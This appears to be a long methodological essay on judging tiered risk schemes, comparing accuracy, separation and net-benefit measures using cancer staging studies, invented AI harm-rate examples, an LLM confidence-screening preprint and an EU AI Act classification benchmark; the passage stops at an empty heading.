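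Counting the stages that fail a test can also be misleading. In *Comparison of a Tumor-Ratio–Metastasis Staging System and the 8th AJCC TNM Staging*, five of the official system's six stages failed because they contained significantly different subgroups, compared with two of six in a rival scheme. But the result for one of the official stages came from comparing 150 patients with a subgroup of two. A separate set of patients provides stronger evidence for the rival, since all six official stages failed there and only one of the rival's did.

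In the AI example, the harm rates of 7 and 33 per cent come from only 15 systems each. The 95 per cent range for the difference is about −3 to 52 percentage points, which includes zero, so the tier would pass a conventional test of uniformity. With the same rates in 60 systems each, the range would be about 13 to 40 points and the tier would fail, and its hazard consistency score would rise from 3.6 to 14.3. With enough data, even a trivial difference between two tiers becomes statistically significant. If each tier had a million systems, harm rates of 2.0 and 2.1 per cent would probably be significantly different.

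Analysts can reduce this dependence by deciding beforehand how large a difference would justify different safeguards, then comparing the whole range of plausible differences with that figure. If they choose 10 points, a range of −3 to 52 doesn't settle whether to divide the tier, while a range of 13 to 40 is enough to justify dividing it. They could call the tier uniform only if the whole range lay between −10 and 10. With harm rates of about 20 per cent, that would take well over 100 systems in each half, far more than any developer has in its top tier.

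## When accuracy and separation favour different schemes

In 2010 the official staging system for stomach cancer moved from its sixth edition to its seventh. *The New American Joint Committee on Cancer/International Union Against Cancer Staging System*, a 2012 study by Dikken and colleagues, compared the two editions on the same 2,196 patients. The older edition was more accurate overall, but the newer one better separated patients whom the older one had wrongly grouped together.

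### Two editions, one set of patients

Surgeons in New York and the Netherlands had removed each patient's tumour completely. The researchers followed the patients for a median of about eight years and counted deaths from the cancer itself. The newer edition has more stages and defines its categories by different numbers of affected lymph nodes. It gave 59 per cent of patients a new stage. The table omits the two mildest stages, which didn't change. The study excluded anyone whose cancer had reached distant organs, but the table still includes the older edition's stage IV because that edition also used it for very extensive local disease.

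| Older edition | Patients | Five-year survival | Stage in the newer edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| IB | 430 | 83.4% | 220 in IB, 210 in IIA |
| II | 467 | 55.3% | 61 in IIA, 307 in IIB, 99 in IIIA |
| IIIA | 421 | 37.5% | 163 in IIIA, 258 in IIIB |
| IIIB | 181 | 14.0% | All in IIIC |
| IV | 186 | 14.4% | 1 in IIB, 1 in IIIA, 44 in IIIB, 140 in IIIC |

The older stage II combined patients with very different prospects. The newer edition divided them into three groups, and survival differed significantly between all three. It also put most patients from the older stages IIIB and IV, who had almost the same prospects, into a single stage. But it divided the older stage IIIA into two groups whose survival didn't differ significantly (P = 0.26).

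Dikken and colleagues also tested each pair of adjacent stages. Two of the six pairs in the older edition showed no significant difference, compared with three of the seven in the newer one. These counts are a crude guide because the non-significant gaps varied in size. Five-year survival in the older stages IIIB and IV differed by less than half a percentage point. In the newer stages IB and IIA it was 87.5 and 77.5 per cent (P = 0.09), a gap that a larger study might well have confirmed.

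| Measure | Older edition | Newer edition | Choice on this measure alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordance | 0.711 | 0.697 | Older |
| Brier score | 0.158 | 0.156 | No clear winner |
| Adjacent steps with no significant difference | 2 of 6 | 3 of 7 | Older, narrowly |
| Patients from the older stage II | One mixed stage | Three distinct groups | Newer |

The fall in concordance is small but unlikely to be due to chance (P < 0.01). It is larger relative to what each edition could have achieved. The newer edition has fewer ties, so its highest possible concordance was 0.853, compared with 0.818 for the older one. The older edition achieved 66 per cent of the possible improvement over guessing, and the newer one 56 per cent.

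The newer edition scored lower because many of the ties it broke came out in the wrong order. These figures imply that it put about 55 per cent of all pairs of patients in the right order, up from 53 per cent, but about 16 per cent in the wrong order, up from 11. Extra stages raised the maximum possible concordance in Dikken and colleagues' own results, which suggests the opposite of their claim that concordance has a built-in penalty for schemes with more categories.

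The New York records had helped guide the revision, which should have given the newer edition an advantage. But all the patients were from Western hospitals, and a Chinese study of 1,503 patients had found the newer edition more accurate. Dikken and colleagues object that the Chinese team measured how well the stages fitted its own data rather than their predictive accuracy.

A scheme can even be more accurate than an alternative when its tiers are in the wrong order. In *TNM Staging of Colorectal Cancer Should be Reconsidered*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2016) tested an alternative to the official bowel cancer stages on 2,080 Chinese patients. Among those with rectal cancer, the official stages fitted the survival data slightly better, although only the alternative had the stages in the right order.

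### A finer scheme with a better score

The invented scheme sorts 100 AI systems into three tiers, in which 1 of 50, 6 of 30 and 10 of 20 systems caused harm. Suppose a designer proposes splitting the middle tier by how independently the systems act. Two of the 15 less independent systems caused harm, as did four of the 15 more independent ones.

| | Three tiers | Four tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Concordance | 0.830 | 0.840 |
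| Brier score | 0.1078 | 0.1065 |
| Harm rate in the middle of the scheme | 20% | 13% and 27% |

The four-tier scheme scores better on both measures of accuracy, but the evidence for the new boundary is very weak. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.65, which means that if the designer had divided the 30 systems at random into two groups of 15, the six harmful ones would have split at least as unevenly as two and four about 65 per cent of the time.

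If the true rate is 20 per cent in both halves, the gains will disappear on new systems, like the gains from the random split described earlier. Developers of the more independent systems will then pay for stricter safeguards because of a difference that doesn't exist.

The boundary could also be real, because with so few systems the 95 per cent range for the difference in harm rates runs from about −15 to 42 percentage points. Neither the better accuracy nor the failed test of separation settles whether to adopt the fourth tier.

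### Net benefit

Net benefit measures whether a scheme leads to better decisions. It comes from medicine, where doctors use it to judge tests and prediction models:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP (true positives) is the number of harmful systems that receive safeguards, FP (false positives) is the number of harmless systems that do, and n is the total number of systems. The boundary p is the probability of harm at which safeguards become worthwhile under the cost rule. Multiplying FP by p/(1 − p) puts false positives in the same unit as true positives.

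At p = 0.20 the fraction is one quarter, so four false alarms offset one correct detection. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* uses the same boundary in a medical example, where missing a cancer is four times as harmful as an unnecessary invasive procedure.

| Systems that receive safeguards | TP | FP | Net benefit at p = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
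| All 100 | 17 | 83 | −0.0375 |
| Three tiers: high only | 10 | 10 | 0.0750 |
| Three tiers: middle and high | 16 | 34 | 0.0750 |
| Four tiers: upper middle and high | 14 | 21 | 0.0875 |

With three tiers, protecting the middle tier does not change net benefit because its harm rate is exactly at the boundary. With four, the developer can protect only the riskier half. The gain of 0.0125 in net benefit equals catching 1.25 more harmful systems per 100 with no extra false alarms.

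That gain exists only if the two halves have different true rates. If both have a true rate of 20 per cent, the upper half will contain three harmful systems and 12 harmless ones on average. The four-tier scheme will then protect 13 harmful systems and 22 harmless ones, and its net benefit will fall back to 0.075.

Even if the split is real, it is useful only when the boundary for some safeguard lies between the two halves' harm rates of 13 and 27 per cent. Both rates fall between the earlier boundaries of 5 per cent for monitoring and 30 per cent for delay, so a developer using those boundaries would treat the two halves alike.

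Kerr, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Net Reclassification Indices for Evaluating Risk Prediction Instruments*, extend net benefit to schemes with several responses by giving each tier its own benefit for a harmful case and cost for a harmless one. Under the earlier costs, delaying release prevents a further $70 million of loss if the system is harmful and costs a further $30 million if it is harmless. Dividing the middle tier by test score, as in the previous section, gave an upper half with five harmful systems and ten harmless ones. Delaying all 15 would save 5 × $70 million − 10 × $30 million, or $50 million. Dividing the tier by independence would save nothing, although it also improves concordance. Kerr and colleagues knew of nobody who had used the method in practice, because it is hard to put a figure on every benefit and cost.

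### Why accuracy can't replace it

Two schemes can have the same concordance but very different consequences. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) compares two hypothetical tests for a disease that affects 20 per cent of patients. One test catches 95 per cent of the sick but wrongly flags half of the healthy, while the other catches half of the sick and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the healthy.

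Among 1,000 AI systems, of which 200 are harmful, the first test would miss 10 harmful systems and raise 400 false alarms, while the second would miss 100 and raise 40. Both have a concordance of 0.725. The second has the better Brier score, 0.117 against 0.139, because most systems are harmless and it rarely flags those. But if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the first test has a much higher net benefit, 0.169 against 0.098. Applying protections to every system without testing would have a net benefit of 0.158, which is also higher than the second test's.

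*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reviews 32 measures and warns that good concordance and calibration don't establish that a model is fit to guide decisions. Its example is ADNEX, which estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. With a boundary of 10 per cent, ADNEX recommended advanced surgery for 578 of 894 women, of whom 414 had cancer. Compared with giving everyone advanced surgery, it would have spared 296 women an unnecessarily extensive operation but missed 20 cancers.

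A boundary of 10 per cent means that nine unnecessary operations are as bad as one missed cancer. Avoiding 296 operations therefore makes up for missing about 33 cancers. ADNEX missed only 20, so its net benefit is slightly higher than that of operating on everyone (0.44 against 0.43). Its concordance of 0.91 doesn't show whether avoiding those operations justified missing 20 cancers, although it sounds far more impressive than the net benefit.

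Van Calster and colleagues still recommend reporting concordance and calibration. If a scheme has a low net benefit, these can help show whether the designers need better information about the systems or only better estimates of the harm rate in each tier.

### Comparing two schemes on the same cases

To compare two schemes fairly, evaluators assign every system a tier under both without knowing which systems caused harm. Analysts then cross-tabulate the ratings, with one scheme in the rows and the other in the columns, and count the harmful and harmless systems in each cell. The table of stomach cancer patients, for example, shows that the newer stage IIIC combines two older stages with nearly identical survival, which a total for each stage would not reveal.

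The most informative cases are those that the two schemes classify differently. *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* (Cook, 2018) describes a check called reclassification calibration, which compares the observed harm rate in each cell with the rate each scheme predicted. The older, three-tier scheme predicts three harmful systems in each half of the invented middle tier. The analysts found two and four, so its prediction was off by only one system in each half. If a scheme needs replacing, its predictions should be noticeably worse than this in the cells where the two schemes differ.

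Analysts should then estimate how much of the difference between the schemes is due to chance, which they can do by bootstrapping. A computer draws 100 systems at random from the original 100, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear several times and others not at all. It scores both schemes on that sample, records the difference, and repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95 per cent of the recorded differences give a range for the true difference. For the gain in concordance from 0.830 to 0.840, the range would be roughly −0.01 to 0.03.

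Both schemes must be scored on the same bootstrap samples, so that much of the random variation cancels out when they are compared. This helps explain how Dikken and colleagues, who also used bootstrapping, could detect a fall in concordance of only 0.014.

Bootstrapping can't correct for a boundary that the designers chose by looking at the same outcomes. It can also mislead analysts who recalculate each tier's harm rate in every sample. Splitting a tier and fitting a separate rate to each part can never worsen the Brier score on the data used for fitting, so the four-tier scheme would match or beat the other scheme in all 1,000 samples. The predicted rates therefore need to come from systems other than the ones being scored.

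Some statisticians doubt that a decision should wait for statistical significance. Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, argue that people forced to decide should choose the option with the highest expected utility. That is right if the developer must pick a scheme today, but the raw net benefit of 0.0875 is higher than the expected net benefit when there is a good chance that the split is meaningless. If that chance is one half, and the rates are 13 and 27 per cent otherwise, the expected gain is about 0.006 rather than 0.0125. The burden of running a fourth tier could easily outweigh that gain. The developer can also usually keep the present scheme while it collects more data.

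### Reclassification indices

Researchers have tried to summarise the cases that move in a single number. The best known is the net reclassification index (NRI), which Pencina and colleagues introduced in 2008. For AI systems, it would be:

NRI = (share of harmful systems that move up − share that move down) + (share of harmless systems that move down − share that move up)

The index became popular because useful new information often barely changes concordance. By 2013, about 800 papers had used the term and cited the original paper. But its results can be hard to interpret. Kerr and colleagues show this with a heart disease study in which researchers added a measure of calcium in the heart's arteries to an existing risk model and counted the people whose estimated five-year risk was above 10 per cent.

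| Estimated risk above 10% | Developed heart disease (209 people) | Did not (5,669 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Existing model | 37 | 248 |
| With the calcium measure | 77 | 404 |
| Change | +40 | +156 |

The new model correctly flagged 40 more of the 209 people who developed heart disease, but wrongly flagged 156 more of the 5,669 who didn't, so it made 116 more mistakes overall. Its NRI is still positive, at 40/209 − 156/5,669, or 0.164, which suggests an improvement. This is because the index gives the two groups equal weight despite their different sizes.

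Kerr and colleagues regard the extra false alarms as an important problem. But counting all mistakes equally is also a judgement about how bad each kind is, and probably the wrong one here. If 10 per cent is the right boundary for treatment, one miss is as bad as nine false alarms. The 156 false alarms then offset about 17 of the 40 extra catches, leaving the new model ahead by the equivalent of 23 catches.

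With three or more tiers, the ordinary NRI also counts a move from low to high the same as a move from low to middle, so Kerr and colleagues advise against using it for such schemes. With two tiers, a version that weights moves by their harms and benefits is identical to the change in net benefit, so there is little reason to give it a separate name.

The NRI also has a more basic fault. In *The Net Reclassification Index (NRI)*, Pepe, Fang and colleagues (2013) found that it is likely to be positive even when a new measurement has no predictive value and is tested on a large, separate dataset. This can happen when the new model's probabilities are badly calibrated. Poor calibration can't produce large gains in net benefit or the Brier score in the same way.

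Opinions differ on whether the index should still be used. Cook accepts it if researchers fix clinically meaningful tiers in advance and report the results separately for people with and without the disease. Van Calster and colleagues call it invalid, although one of them, Ewout Steyerberg, had helped to extend it in 2011.

The NRI is an especially poor choice for comparing two different schemes, because "up" and "down" may not mean the same thing in both. In the stomach cancer study, all 181 patients in the older stage IIIB moved up to IIIC, while 140 patients in the older stage IV moved down to it. The two groups had almost the same survival. The cross-tabulation shows this pattern, but an index that counts moves would treat the relabelling as a real change.

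### Choosing the criterion by purpose

People who use tiers to forecast or rank, such as insurers or an inspector who has time to examine only ten systems, should judge a scheme by its predictive accuracy. Two similar adjacent tiers do them little harm.

Judging tiers by accuracy is almost an argument against having them, since the underlying score usually forecasts better. Doctors have tools that predict an individual patient's survival from stomach cancer much more accurately than the official stages do. Dikken and colleagues point out that prognosis is only one of five purposes of staging, along with planning treatment, evaluating its results, exchanging information and supporting research. An insurer who can get the score should use it instead of the tier. Accuracy is still the right test when developers publish only the tiers, or when two schemes draw on different information.

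Separation should come first when each tier triggers fixed safeguards. The safeguards then burden everyone just above a boundary but don't protect people affected by the systems just below it, which is hard to justify if the systems on either side are equally dangerous. By this standard, the evidence doesn't support dividing the invented middle tier, but it does support dividing the older stage II, provided doctors would treat the resulting groups differently.

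Critics could reply that AI developers will almost never have enough data to prove separation. If the true harm rates were 13 and 27 per cent, a study would need about 185 systems in each half for a 90 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Requiring proof would mean merging nearly every pair of tiers for the most capable models, including pairs with large differences in danger. This is a serious objection, and it justifies setting different standards of evidence for boundaries depending on why they were proposed. If the only reason for a boundary is a pattern in past incidents, designers should confirm the pattern on new systems before adding the boundary. If a boundary has an independent reason, such as an analysis of what an attacker would need, they should keep it until a large enough sample shows that the tiers are practically alike.

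When accuracy and separation favour different schemes, the choice should depend on the consequences of the decisions each scheme leads to. For stomach cancer, that would mean choosing a treatment, agreeing on the risk at which it becomes worthwhile, and calculating how many patients would be treated correctly under each edition. Dikken and colleagues didn't do this, so their results can't show which edition would lead to better care.

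Net benefit also has a weakness, because whoever sets p may be able to choose which scheme comes out ahead. The four-tier scheme is ahead when p is 20 per cent and level when p is 5 or 30 per cent. Analysts can reduce this problem with a decision curve, which plots net benefit across a range of boundaries. For ADNEX, discussions with doctors from several countries produced a range of 5 to 40 per cent, and throughout that range the model did better than operating on everyone or no one. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) suggests labelling the horizontal axis "preference", because people with different boundaries differ in how much they fear a miss.

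If one scheme does better across the whole range, people who weigh the losses differently can still agree on it. If the curves cross, more data may not resolve the dispute, because it is partly about whose losses matter. A regulator should therefore set the range before anyone sees the results, and preferably not leave that choice to the company whose models are under review.

Decision curves are least useful for the rarest disasters, where the cost rule is also hard to apply. Cook similarly argues that a medical model with a boundary of 1 in 2,000 would have to be very precise to distinguish between people at such low risk. For the top tiers of an AI scheme, net benefit can only show how much depends on the designers' assumptions.

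## Detecting overlapping middle tiers

Adjacent tiers overlap if nobody can tell their members apart by the outcome the tiers are meant to track. Overlap is most likely between middle tiers. Measures of a whole scheme, including net benefit, can miss it, so analysts have to check for it directly.

### Why middle tiers blur

Designers usually have clear cases in mind for the top and bottom tiers. The middle often gets the rest, such as systems that seem too risky for the bottom tier but not risky enough for the top, or systems that evaluators couldn't place. Raters also tend to agree least on middle tiers, because each has two boundaries instead of one.

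Poor wording makes this worse. *The importance of rating scales in measuring patient-reported outcomes* (Khadka, Gothwal and colleagues, 2012) examined 17 questionnaires using answers from 614 patients waiting for cataract surgery. One questionnaire offered "not at all", "hardly at all" and "a little" as separate answers, and patients couldn't reliably distinguish between all its options. Another put "unsure" in the middle of a scale from true to false, although someone who doesn't know the answer isn't halfway between the two. Scales with ten options also worked badly. The team recommends four or five options, each with its own label.

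A middle tier of doubtful cases can easily look like a real intermediate level of risk. Suppose low-tier systems have a 2 per cent chance of causing harm and high-tier systems a 50 per cent chance. Evaluators are unsure where 20 systems belong, so they put them in a middle tier, but ten of these really belong in the low tier and ten in the high one. The middle tier's expected harm rate is 26 per cent, so the averages rise from tier to tier, even though every system in the middle tier has a risk of either 2 or 50 per cent.

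### Comparing each tier with its neighbour

For each pair of adjacent tiers, analysts should report the size of the difference in outcomes and the range of values compatible with the data. For yes-or-no outcomes, they can use the difference in harm rates. For numerical outcomes, they can pair each case from one tier with each case from the other and report how often the higher-tier case has the worse outcome. A share of one half means complete overlap.

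A non-significant difference doesn't prove that two groups overlap, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. If the true harm rates in the two halves of the invented middle tier were 13 and 27 per cent, a study with 15 systems in each half would have at best a 15 per cent chance of detecting the difference. An 80 per cent chance would require about 137 systems in each half.

To show that two tiers overlap, analysts need to set an equivalence margin in advance, which is the largest difference that wouldn't justify different safeguards. The tiers overlap for practical purposes if every plausible difference falls within the margin, and they are distinct if every plausible difference is above it. The table uses invented data and a margin of 5 percentage points.

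| Harmful systems in the lower and upper tiers | Difference in points | 95% range | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 15 and 4 of 15 | 13 | −15 to 42 | Undetermined |
| 20 of 100 and 21 of 100 | 1 | −10 to 12 | Undetermined |
| 40 of 300 and 80 of 300 | 13 | 7 to 20 | Distinct |
| 600 of 3,000 and 630 of 3,000 | 1 | −1 to 3 | Overlapping |
| 6,000 of 30,000 and 6,300 of 30,000 | 1 | 0.4 to 1.6 | Overlapping, although statistically significant |

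Observed harm rates of 20 and 21 per cent don't establish that two tiers overlap if each tier has only 100 systems. Suppose both tiers had a true rate of 20 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the difference was under 5 points, using the conventional 90 per cent confidence interval, analysts would need about 1,100 systems in each tier. With a margin of 10 points, they would need about 270. There are too few of the most capable AI models to meet these requirements, so the result for them will usually be "undetermined".

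A single margin is also a simplification, because the importance of a difference between two rates depends on whether a response boundary lies between them. With the earlier boundaries of 5 per cent for monitoring and 30 per cent for delay, tiers with rates of 13 and 27 per cent both need monitoring, while a tier at 28 per cent needs monitoring and one at 32 per cent needs delay.

### Resampling the order of the tiers

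Bootstrapping can show how easily chance could change the order of the tiers. In the single-author preprint *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, Cacioli (2026) applied it to a scheme that sorts language models by whether their confidence is informative. Twenty models each answered 524 questions. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet that it was correct.

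A set of checks adapted from clinical personality tests then placed each model in one of three tiers. Invalid models had a clear fault, such as keeping nearly every answer whether it was right or wrong. Valid models passed the checks. Indeterminate models had a possible fault that the evidence couldn't confirm. The outcome was concordance, meaning how often a model was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one.

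| Tier | Models | Concordance of each model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 3 | 0.031, 0.518, 0.522 | 0.357 |
| Indeterminate | 3 | 0.483, 0.565, 0.615 | 0.554 |
| Valid | 14 | 0.539 to 0.717 | 0.624 |

The averages are in the expected order, and the tiers explain 47 per cent of the variation in concordance (η² = 0.47). But very little of that comes from having a separate middle tier, because merging it with the Valid tier would lower η² only to 0.44.

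Cacioli reports a large difference between the Valid and Invalid tiers, but this comparison leaves out the Indeterminate tier between them. Every Valid model did better than every Invalid one. The published scores also allow a comparison of adjacent tiers. A Valid model did better than an Indeterminate one in 35 of 42 pairs (83 per cent), and an Indeterminate model did better than an Invalid one in 7 of 9 (78 per cent). A standard rank test gives P-values of about 0.09 and 0.40, respectively. With three models in each of the two lower tiers, even 9 out of 9 would have given a P-value of 0.10, so this study could not have shown a significant difference between those two tiers.

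The Indeterminate models also had little in common. Gemma 3 12B did better than five of the Valid models, while Gemma 3 1B did worse than two of the three Invalid ones.

The three tiers kept their order in 78 per cent of Cacioli's bootstrap samples. That figure is uncertain, because redrawing models within each tier from the published scores preserves the order about 94 per cent of the time, and the paper doesn't explain why its result is lower. Every resample of a three-model tier reuses the same three scores, so neither percentage is the probability that the order would hold for new models.

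Much of the apparent gap between the Invalid and Indeterminate averages came from DeepSeek-R1, whose concordance of 0.031 meant that it was nearly always more confident when it was wrong. Without it, the Invalid average would be 0.520, only 0.034 below the Indeterminate average.

That extreme score was an error. *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026), a corrected preprint, replaced the earlier results in November 2026. DeepSeek-R1 had declined to answer 71 of the 72 free-text questions, but the testing software had recorded the refusals as confident answers and the grader had marked them wrong. The new version leaves out the free-text questions, whose grading was unreliable for other models too. It also counts a model as Valid only if its confidence measurably tracks correctness.

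One model is now Invalid, four are Indeterminate and 15 are Valid. DeepSeek-R1 is still Invalid, but now because it withdrew 95 per cent of its correct answers. The other two models that were Invalid became Indeterminate, as did one that was Valid. Of the three models that were originally Indeterminate, only GPT-5.4 nano still is. When Cacioli repeated the classification with half of the questions, only six of the 20 models reliably got the same tier.

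The original comparison was also weak because the tiers and the outcome came from the same answers. To limit this problem, the earlier paper classified models on half of the questions and measured concordance on the other half. The gap between Valid and Invalid models shrank but never reversed. That check still used the same models and the same kind of test, and it left out the middle tier.

The corrected paper also helps explain what the middle tier contains. Cacioli simulated models with known habits and counted how often they were classified as Indeterminate when they made 40 errors and when they made 150.

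| Simulated model | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Indeterminate with 40 errors | Indeterminate with 150 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence is weakly informative | 90% | 75% | 23% | 1% |
| Confidence is weakly misleading | 85% | 95% | 60% | 8% |
| Keeps almost everything | 97% | 97% | 66% | 6% |
| Keeps answers at random | 80% | 80% | 95% | 95% |

With more data, nearly all the weakly informative models become Valid, while most of the misleading ones and those that keep almost all their answers become Invalid. These models were in the middle tier only because there was too little evidence to place them. The models that keep 80 per cent of their answers at random stay in the middle tier because their confidence is uninformative. The tier therefore mixes models that need more data with models whose confidence isn't useful, and the two groups need different responses.

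A separate label for missing evidence lets a developer see that a better test is needed, which isn't clear from "Indeterminate". Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, applied an earlier version of the checks to seven small models and labeled results with too little data "Insufficient". When the models stated their confidence as a number, all seven were Invalid, so the middle tier was empty. When they chose from ten verbal categories instead, six were Insufficient because they got too few answers right or gave too few usable ones.

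### Looking at which tiers get confused

Classification errors can also reveal an overlap, because people or programs will often put members of one tier in another if the two are hard to distinguish. Checking for this requires a table comparing correct tiers with assigned tiers, or at least separate scores for each tier.

*AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* provides such scores for the EU's AI Act. The researchers had a language model write 339 short descriptions of AI systems, each meant to fit one of four tiers. A program built on another language model then looked up relevant articles of the Act and assigned each description to a tier. Precision is the share of descriptions assigned to a tier that belong there, recall is the share of descriptions belonging to a tier that the program assigned to it, and F1 combines the two.

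| Tier | Descriptions | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| High-risk | 86 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Limited | 84 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Minimal | 99 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

The program correctly labelled only about 29 of the 99 minimal-risk descriptions. It labelled about 145 descriptions as limited-risk, and roughly 70 of those labels were wrong. At most 18 of those errors could have come from the prohibited and high-risk tiers, because the program mislabelled only 18 descriptions from those tiers. So it must have labelled about 50 or more minimal-risk descriptions as limited-risk. Merging the minimal and limited tiers would raise the program's overall accuracy from 71 per cent to at least about 85 per cent.

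The researchers blame the Act, which defines prohibited and high-risk systems in detail but doesn't clearly define the other two tiers. Specialists disagree about whether limited risk is a separate tier. Schnitzer and colleagues treat it as one, giving chatbots as an example, but Gasiola and colleagues don't treat it as a separate tier. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) reports a contest in which AI assistants answered questions about the Act. The marking guide required any answer that mentioned "limited risk" to explain that the term isn't a legal definition.

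But the benchmark also has problems that could produce the same confusion. When creating the descriptions, the researchers based limited risk on the Act's articles about transparency and data governance. Article 10, on data governance, sets rules for high-risk systems, so it is an odd basis for a lower tier. The researchers later describe limited-risk systems as those in or near critical fields whose potential for harm is small or manageable. A chatbot for a clothes shop could be limited-risk under the transparency rule and minimal-risk under the later description.

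The descriptions are also synthetic, and the "correct" tier for each is the one the language model was told to write for. The researchers say legal experts still need to validate the descriptions. They tested only one simple program, which they present as a demonstration. The scores are good evidence that this program couldn't separate these two sets of descriptions, but weaker evidence that lawyers couldn't tell real systems in the two tiers apart.

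Even if lawyers had the same difficulty, merging the tiers would be the wrong response, because the Act requires that people be told they are dealing with AI when they use some systems, including chatbots, but imposes no mandatory duties for minimal-risk systems. The boundary would be clearer if it depended on whether any transparency duty applies, rather than on a judgment of whether the risk is "limited" or "minimal".

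### Checking whether the middle is ever the likeliest rating

If several ratings exist for each system, analysts can fit a Rasch model, a form of item response theory named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It estimates how likely each category is at every level of the quality the ratings should measure. For ordered categories, one version is:

ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = B − D − F_k

P_k is the probability of a rating in category k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of a rating in the category below. For AI systems, B would be a system's overall risk, and D would be how risky a system must be to score highly on a particular item, such as autonomy. The threshold F_k is the value of B − D at which the two categories are equally likely. A scale with three categories has two thresholds, F_1 and F_2.

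*Assessment of Testifying Ability in Preschool Children* (Contreras, Prieto and colleagues, 2021) used this model to check a test of whether young children can give evidence as witnesses. Interviewers scored each answer from 83 children as 1 (lacks the ability), 2 (basic ability) or 3 (mastery). The thresholds were −0.64 and 0.64 for language, but 0.61 and −0.61 for memory. The table shows the resulting probability of each score.

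| B − D | Language: 1, 2, 3 | Memory: 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 55%, 38%, 7% | 75%, 15%, 10% |
| 0 | 26%, 49%, 26% | 39%, 21%, 39% |
| 1 | 7%, 38%, 55% | 10%, 15%, 75% |

For language, 2 is the most likely score when B − D is between −0.64 and 0.64, but for memory it never is, so statisticians call the memory thresholds disordered. When B − D for memory reaches 0.61, a 2 becomes as likely as a 1, but a 3 is already 3.4 times as likely as either.

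Three of the four scales had disordered thresholds, so Contreras and colleagues merged scores 1 and 2. They did this on all four scales to keep the scoring uniform, then fitted a simpler model to the new scores. The merging also removed the middle category from the language scale, where it had worked. A safety scheme that used the same tiers for cyber and biological risks could lose a useful boundary in the same way.

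Disordered thresholds aren't always a good reason to merge categories. In *Cross-cultural adaptation of the Caregiver's Feeding Styles Questionnaire (CFSQ) into Indonesian*, Jatnika, Agustiani and colleagues (2026) asked 210 mothers how often they used various methods to get their children to eat. On the scale for controlling behaviour, the thresholds on either side of "rarely" were −0.88 and −0.91, slightly out of order. But mothers who chose higher categories were still more controlling on average, with estimates rising from −0.86 for "never" to −0.36 for "rarely" and 0.15 for "sometimes". The researchers kept all five categories and suggested testing a four-category version later.

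Khadka and colleagues call any scale with disordered thresholds dysfunctional, which seems too strict for risk tiers. Thresholds can be disordered simply because a category covers a narrow range and few cases fall into it. A narrow tier can still be useful if it triggers the right safeguard. Disorder is a reason to check the tier's outcomes and how raters interpret its definition, but it isn't enough to decide whether to remove the tier.

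The statistical model may also be unsuitable. *Evaluating the PANSS using item response theory in forensic psychiatric samples* (Wippel, de Girolamo and colleagues, 2025) examines a scale that rates each symptom of psychosis at one of seven levels, from absent to extreme. The raters had detailed definitions and official training, yet nearly every symptom had disordered thresholds across the 398 patients. The researchers conclude that the raters found some levels too similar. But most patients had fairly mild symptoms, so there was little evidence about the higher levels, and the statistical model fitted the data poorly. The results justify doubts about having seven levels, but they don't reliably show which levels to remove.

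Few AI schemes have suitable data for a Rasch model. The ARC framework's scores for AI agents have the right format, but its seven illustrative agents are far too few. A company or regulator that had rated several hundred agents could use a Rasch model to check whether evaluators treat 2 as a real middle score.

### Merging tiers and fitting the data again

Another check is whether the data justify separate harm rates for two tiers or fit a single merged tier just as well. The comparison needs a penalty for the extra rate because adding a rate can never worsen the fit. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is −2 log L plus 2 for each estimated rate, and lower is better. The table applies it to the two halves of the invented middle tier, where 2 of 15 and 4 of 15 systems caused harm.

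| | Separate rates (13% and 27%) | One rate (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 log L | 29.2 | 30.0 |
| Penalty | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| AIC | 33.2 | 32.0 |

AIC favours merging the halves by only 1.2, which is too little to settle the matter. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), whose penalty here is 3.4 per rate, favours merging by 2.6. Dividing the same tier by test score instead puts 1 harmful system in the lower-scoring half and 5 in the higher-scoring half, and AIC then favours separate rates by 1.6.

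The result also depends on the amount of data. If the rates stayed at 13 and 27 per cent, AIC would favour keeping the halves separate once each had about 36 systems, and BIC once each had about 93. A preference for one rate therefore means only that the available data don't justify estimating two, not that the halves are equally dangerous. Analysts should also repeat the comparison on new systems, because merging tiers that happen to look alike is another way of tuning a scheme to past results.

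Latent-class models do not use the existing tiers. They assume that each system belongs to one of several hidden groups, each with its own pattern of test results. Analysts fit models with two, three or more groups and compare them using BIC or a similar measure. If two groups describe the systems as well as three, the middle tier may not be a distinct type.

Latent-class models need far more data than a comparison of two rates. With eight pass-or-fail tests, a three-group model has to estimate 24 pass rates and two group sizes, and 20 AI models would be far too few for that. A latent-class model can also report separate groups when ability actually varies smoothly. A boundary on a smooth scale can still be useful if systems above it need different safeguards, so risk tiers don't have to match natural groups.

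### Matching the remedy to the cause

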